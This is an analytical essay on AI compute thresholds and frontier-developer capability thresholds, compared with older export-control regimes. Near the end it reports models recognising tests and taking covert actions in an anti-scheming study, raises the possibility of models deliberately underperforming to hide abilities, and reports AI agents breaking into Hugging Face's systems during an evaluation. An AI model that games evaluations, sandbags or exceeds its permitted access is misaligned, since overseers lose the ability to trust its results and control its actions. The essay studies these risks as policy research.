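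SB 53, which California passed that September, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish some information about its models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and a similar revenue test.

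The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against this kind of company-wide measure. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue would escape the strictest duties.

### Who can change the values

| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
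| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Unchanged |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | State legislature | Unchanged |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had changed them. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

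The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that a better algorithm produces a more capable model from the same number of operations, while more efficient hardware only makes those operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold.

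The Act sets no formula for adjusting the value. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Commission has not done so. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the value in force.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to provide a way to replace training compute as the measure, as well as to change the threshold. The department can recommend such a replacement, though lawmakers may be slow to act.

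### Drift in two directions

A fixed threshold can become outdated as it comes to cover too many models. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010. Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated such trends and projected that, by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent range: 103 to 306) and 81 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (range: 45 to 148). They warned that the database they used may not be representative.

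They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would include a median of 14 to 16 models in the coming years. Such a threshold suits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. Under that definition, a model that used 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 may no longer qualify, even if it can do everything GPT-4 could.

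A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ to keep covering the same abilities. Across the likely range, the new threshold would be between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴. These figures are rough because the study measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate.

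DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold and less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated total, yet V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall about sixfold in the 21 months between the two releases, which is close to the actual difference. The close match is partly luck, and a single pair of models can't confirm a trend.

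Regulators should therefore raise the threshold if their concern is the number of models covered, but lower it if their concern is what models can do, a conflict that Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Lowering it enough to keep up with efficiency gains would cover many ordinary models, since more than 200 already exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2024, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Raising it to 10²⁶ would keep the European workload manageable but miss more models like V3.

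A better understanding of the models could also justify changing the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise if tests show that models just above it are harmless. Society may also get better at defending itself against misuse, so the threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves.

### Whether compute works as a first filter

Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because small models often train on more text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. Llama 3 8B still performed better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's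 point.

She also objects that training compute leaves out inference, when a developer can have a model reason at length or produce many answers and choose the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari describes a hypothetical case in which inference lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do a task that would otherwise need one trained with 10²⁶. A model can clearly become more useful without crossing a training threshold.

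Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. They argue that a compute threshold should only select models for closer study. Evaluations of a selected model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The AI Act partly follows this approach by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

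This approach handles false positives well. If 150 of the 165 models in the projection turn out to be harmless, their developers will have spent money on testing but need not bear the strictest duties forever. It handles false negatives much less well, because a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes the evaluation that would reveal the danger.

The AI Act partly makes up for the limits of its compute threshold by letting the Commission designate models below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can consider factors such as the number of business users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. California's law has no equivalent, so it does not cover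 a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the model's test results.

Models released since 2024 support parts of both arguments. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern broke in 2025 with GPT-5, which the research institute Epoch AI concluded had probably taken less training compute than OpenAI's earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into training a smaller model to reason. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the exception may be temporary.

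GPT-5 is good evidence for Hooker's claim that compute would become less reliable for ranking models. It weakens the filter argument less, because that argument only requires the most capable models to exceed the threshold. GPT-5 probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would still have met the European threshold. It is harder to tell whether it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, because OpenAI did not publish a total. DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger counterexample to the filter argument, since it was a capable model that fell below both thresholds.

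Later models also weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators measure only pre-training, the initial run on a huge body of text. Their reason was that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, as for its pre-training. Measuring only pre-training would have missed about half the total. The AI Act and SB 53 both count later stages, which now looks like the better choice.

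Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to train with less compute. This is true, but the effect is probably minor, since using less compute already saves a developer millions of dollars. Deliberate avoidance is more plausible for the executive order's biological threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could have avoided it by keeping such data below half of the total. The rule also seems to have covered at least one harmless model, since xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold without posing any clear new danger.

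Hooker would replace a fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The percentile would limit the number of regulated models even in a year when many more models were dangerous, so regulators would have to rely mostly on the other measures in the index to identify the dangerous ones.

### Comparison with the computer-speed limits

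AI thresholds become outdated faster than the old limits on computer exports. The main computer limit rose about 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, while six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the compute used for leading AI models by about 4,000. The computer limits also became outdated mainly by being too low as computers got faster, because a given weapon calculation needed roughly the same speed each year. For AI, the compute needed for a given ability falls while the largest training runs grow, so a fixed threshold misses smaller models that have the ability and also covers models that are no longer among the largest. Neither raising nor lowering the threshold can correct both errors.

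A buyer could avoid the computer rules by building a cluster of small units, but a training-compute threshold counts the whole run, so dividing the work among 10,000 chips doesn't reduce the total. Dividing it among models or companies is still a problem. Suppose a developer trains three models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines their answers. Each model is below the European threshold, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above it. In 2024, Hooker found no guidance on whether to add such totals together, and noted that training spread across many owners' computers may be impossible to trace. The AI Act does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of this gap.

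Officials depend on companies for evidence, as they did with the computer limits. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify the compute totals that developers report. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but each company's records cover only work on its own machines, and some large developers own their data centres. Developers also have little reason to volunteer evidence that a model below the threshold is dangerous. The EU's scientific panel could supply that evidence if it can get access to models whose developers have no duty to notify the Commission.

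## AI capability thresholds compared with the older regimes

Training compute can serve as a first filter for choosing which models to test, but the safeguards a model then receives depend mostly on its developer's capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.

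### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists in developing a new weapon, from design to release. The notes to CB-2 describe a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates, a pool of perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

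Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's has a cyber threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them "without a person guiding each step".

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its biological and cyber thresholds on whether a model helps attackers enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer to a limit on risk than the other two companies' wording, but evaluators still have to infer the harm from what the model can do.

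| Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Filters for dangerous requests and answers, and controls against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The same two people | Similar protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers about likely threats |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards before release |
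| OpenAI, "Critical" in cyber | The same | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a written safety case before general release |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's decisions. At all three companies, a model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale if it has the required safeguards.

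### From a harm back to an ability

The IAEA starts with an injury and works back through an exposure scenario to an amount of radioactive material. AI developers also start with a harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the three policies contain no calculation that leads from the harm to the threshold. A simple one would be

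extra deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose 2 to 20 groups a year try to release a deadly microbe, a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model would then cause an average of 200 to 8,000 extra deaths a year. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to commit mass murder, which evaluators can't learn by testing a model. A capability threshold covers only the increase in the chance of success, and Anthropic's CB-1 describes even that with the word "significantly" instead of a number.

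Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds do not necessarily replace a risk estimate, and can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Publishing an estimate would help even if its range were as wide as 200 to 8,000, because critics could dispute the inputs, as they do with the IAEA's D-values.

The developers have been more careful about what they compare a model with. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools, so somebody has to decide which tools count. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's baseline for its biological threshold is the tools available in 2021.

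Comparing each model with a fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, and three successive models raise it to 3, 4.5 and 6.75 percent. Each model multiplies the previous chance by only 1.5, but the third makes success about 3.4 times as likely as it was without AI. NRC staff had a similar worry about repeated small diversions of nuclear material.

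### What the tests measure

Explosives laboratories can burn real fireworks, although small-scale tests don't always predict how a full container will behave. Evaluators can't safely test CB-1 by asking novices to make a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions, ratings of the model's advice, and laboratory work with harmless materials.

AI models do very well on some written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent on it, roughly twice the average for expert virologists. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist said that Claude Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

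The evidence from practical work is much weaker. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial found no benefit, but it could not rule out that AI had nearly doubled the completion rate.

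The trial is good evidence that, in 2025, models with high scores on written tests did not make most novices competent in the laboratory. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an experiment has gone wrong. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable.

Written tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that answers them all may still be of little practical help. The UN's first series of explosives tests has a similar role, since a substance that doesn't react needs no further testing. But AI models now pass many of the tests that used to rule out danger, which evaluators call saturated tests.

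METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same difficulty with its measure of how well models work on their own. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A higher estimate still shows that a model is very capable, but evaluators can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

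Evaluators can measure cyber abilities more directly because they can let a model attack real software without harming anyone, then report the flaws to its maintainers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes results for a specialised model that OpenAI released to selected customers in November 2026. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

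OpenAI reported these figures itself, but Mozilla's ratings provide some outside confirmation. The results also closely match what the "Critical" threshold describes, whereas a written biology exam is several steps removed from a weapon. The results don't show how much damage an attacker could do, which also depends on how quickly computer owners install the fixes.

### When the tests are inconclusive

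When tests are inconclusive, developers rely on expert judgement, as HHS does with select agents. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold or if the stricter safeguards were already in place. The company therefore needed those safeguards to release a model it could not show was far enough from the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

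Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also took a precautionary approach when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology that July and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber in February 2026. The UN does the same in its default table for fireworks and its draft rules for untested batteries. This approach to doubt seems right because the developer is in the best position to produce better evidence.

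Precaution only works if a company is willing to admit doubt about whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised not to rely only on those assessments.

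The reasoning behind a judgement can also be hard to match to the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview to have probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model's specific advice saved even experts substantial time. But CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and saving experts time doesn't show that those people could finish the job. The judgement was probably sensible as a precaution, though it would be easier to assess if Anthropic gave each kind of evidence an explicit weight, as Pillai and colleagues did for pathogens.

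HHS consults federal experts who don't work for the laboratories it regulates, and it asks for public comments. At the AI companies, the people who make threshold decisions work for the company that wants to sell the model.

### When competitors have a similar model

Governments relaxed controls on computers and satellite images partly because they were available from other countries. All three AI companies have a comparable provision. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind stated in 2025 that whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

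Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed itself to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay a model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
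- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Both also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 but not the research threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic says it might pause in other situations too.

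Anthropic's reason for changing its policy is that if the more careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The Commerce Department made a similar argument when it allowed American companies to sell sharper radar images because foreign companies already did. But Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it based the change on a forecast. The White House also relied on a forecast in 2002, when it raised the computer threshold to allow for servers that most of the manufacturers it named were not making.

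Recent events fit the forecast only partly. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Competition evidently did not stop either company from slowing down, but it might if another developer released a much stronger model while they waited.

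A competitor's model also has to be available to people who would misuse it. If its safeguards work, it gives a terrorist no more help than before, so it doesn't justify another company weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's wording accounts for this by referring to competitors without comparable safeguards. But a developer can't easily inspect a competitor's internal controls, and two companies could each relax their safeguards because they believe the other's are inadequate.

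Anthropic also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report explaining a decision to proceed if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in that decision. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. This is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but the Commerce Department's satellite rule has a stronger safeguard, because the company does not decide for itself whether others sell "substantially the same" data.

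### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

AI developers revise their thresholds much faster than governments revise their control lists. Anthropic published five versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.4, in the 19 weeks between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A change to the Wassenaar list takes roughly 15 to 22 months to go from proposal to American law.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters |
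| July 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI treated models as "High" in biology and then in cyber | Precaution, without proof that they had crossed the threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause | Competition between developers |
| May 2026 | Anthropic reworded CB-2 | The new wording better matched the threat |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cyber | More evidence and further evaluations |

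Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. The company's reasoning is plausible, since a few dishonest employees probably matter less for CB-1 than thousands of users whose requests aren't filtered. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had found a mistake in it or because it was about to fall short of it.

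Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was based partly on the company's experience with its own thresholds. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made it hard to use the thresholds as clear lines for public agreement. It also cites a political climate that had made a strict federal law unlikely. Unclear tests are a good reason to look for better tests or add a margin of safety, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because that promise mattered most when nobody could show that a model was safe.

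The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with openly announcing that it would not keep its earlier commitments. He also says the original policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones and influenced laws in California and New York. But he argues that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. His argument seems fair, because competitors have little reason to make a promise if another company drops its own when it becomes hard to keep.

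The rewording of CB-2 received much less attention. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model that could replace a leading specialist throughout the process. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that greatly speeds up such a team's work but can't replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. An independent reviewer could settle the question by applying both versions to the same test results.

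At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the public has no chance to comment first. The CDC asked for comments long before *Brucella* came off the select agent list, but the process was very slow. A compromise would be to publish proposed changes a month in advance, except those that add safeguards.

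Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, so people are less likely to forget an old condition the way American officials forgot the quantity cap that once came with the 20 percent enrichment line.

The "Critical" rating for Astra shows that revisions can also make safeguards stricter. OpenAI first announced that the model might reach that level and confirmed it after further evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also decided to rewrite its framework. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duties that a threshold imposes only at release would have applied too late, because the harm happened during testing. The UN's explosives classes have a similar limit, since a class adequate for transport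 may be inadequate for storage.

### Problems the older regimes did not have

An AI developer writes the capability thresholds for its own products, measures the products against them and can revise them. Nvidia, by contrast, designed the H20 to fit a government limit that it could not change. Crossing a threshold is expensive for an AI developer. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. thezvi concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trust, because Anthropic can change its policy at any time.

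Governments may know too little about the newest models to write good thresholds, which is the usual defence of leaving thresholds to companies, but someone outside the company could still check the measurements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of independent audit, with more access to confidential information at each level. It recommends the first level for all leading developers and, in the near term, the second for those with the most advanced models. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically feasible, and only the fourth would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company.

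About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right. Its policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Extending that requirement to CB-2 would be a modest step, since the policy already describes how to choose the reviewers.

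A second problem is that, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a model's ability depends on how people use it, including the instructions and tools they give it. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had run some evaluations without selecting the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step.

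Explosives laboratories deal with a similar problem by testing the package as the manufacturer would ship it. AI developers can likewise test a model with the best tools an attacker is likely to have, and OpenAI's description of Astra assumes the right tools and access. But users can build better tools after a model's release, whereas a package usually stays the same in transit. A computer with empty slots for more processors is a closer parallel. One proposal for the old export controls was to judge such a machine by its highest possible speed.

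Developers can't calculate a model's highest possible ability in that way. Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. The company later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. Repeating the tests after release, whenever somebody develops a much better tool, would be a more reliable substitute.

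A third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the drop, so the real improvement may be smaller. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

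The study measured behaviour rather than ability, but a model that recognised a test could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. There is a precedent in diesel cars, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. European regulators now measure emissions on the road as well. AI developers can similarly make tests resemble ordinary work and monitor models after release. They can also train a copy of a model to do well on a dangerous task, which makes a hidden ability harder to miss. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas engineers wrote Volkswagen's software and investigators could find it.

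Finally, a threshold defined by describing an ability has no unit of measurement. Anyone with the specifications can calculate how far the H20 falls below the chip limit, but nobody can calculate how far a model falls below CB-1. Anthropic has tried to add numbers to its threshold for automating AI research, which a model can cross by doubling the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means two years of progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But the company still has to estimate what the normal rate would have been without AI. It clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

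Regulators can set controls without a unit of measurement. The select agent list has no single scale of danger, and laboratories can still use it to find out what they must do. The lack of a number also makes it harder to design a product that falls just below the limit. But laboratories can look up an agent by name, while an AI developer has to decide what "significantly help" means each time it tests a model.

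Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues could supply a number for biology, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A company could then set its threshold at, for example, a doubling. But if 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, researchers need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. Developers would also need to run such a trial quickly, because the models tested in the 2026 trial were already more than six months old when its results appeared.
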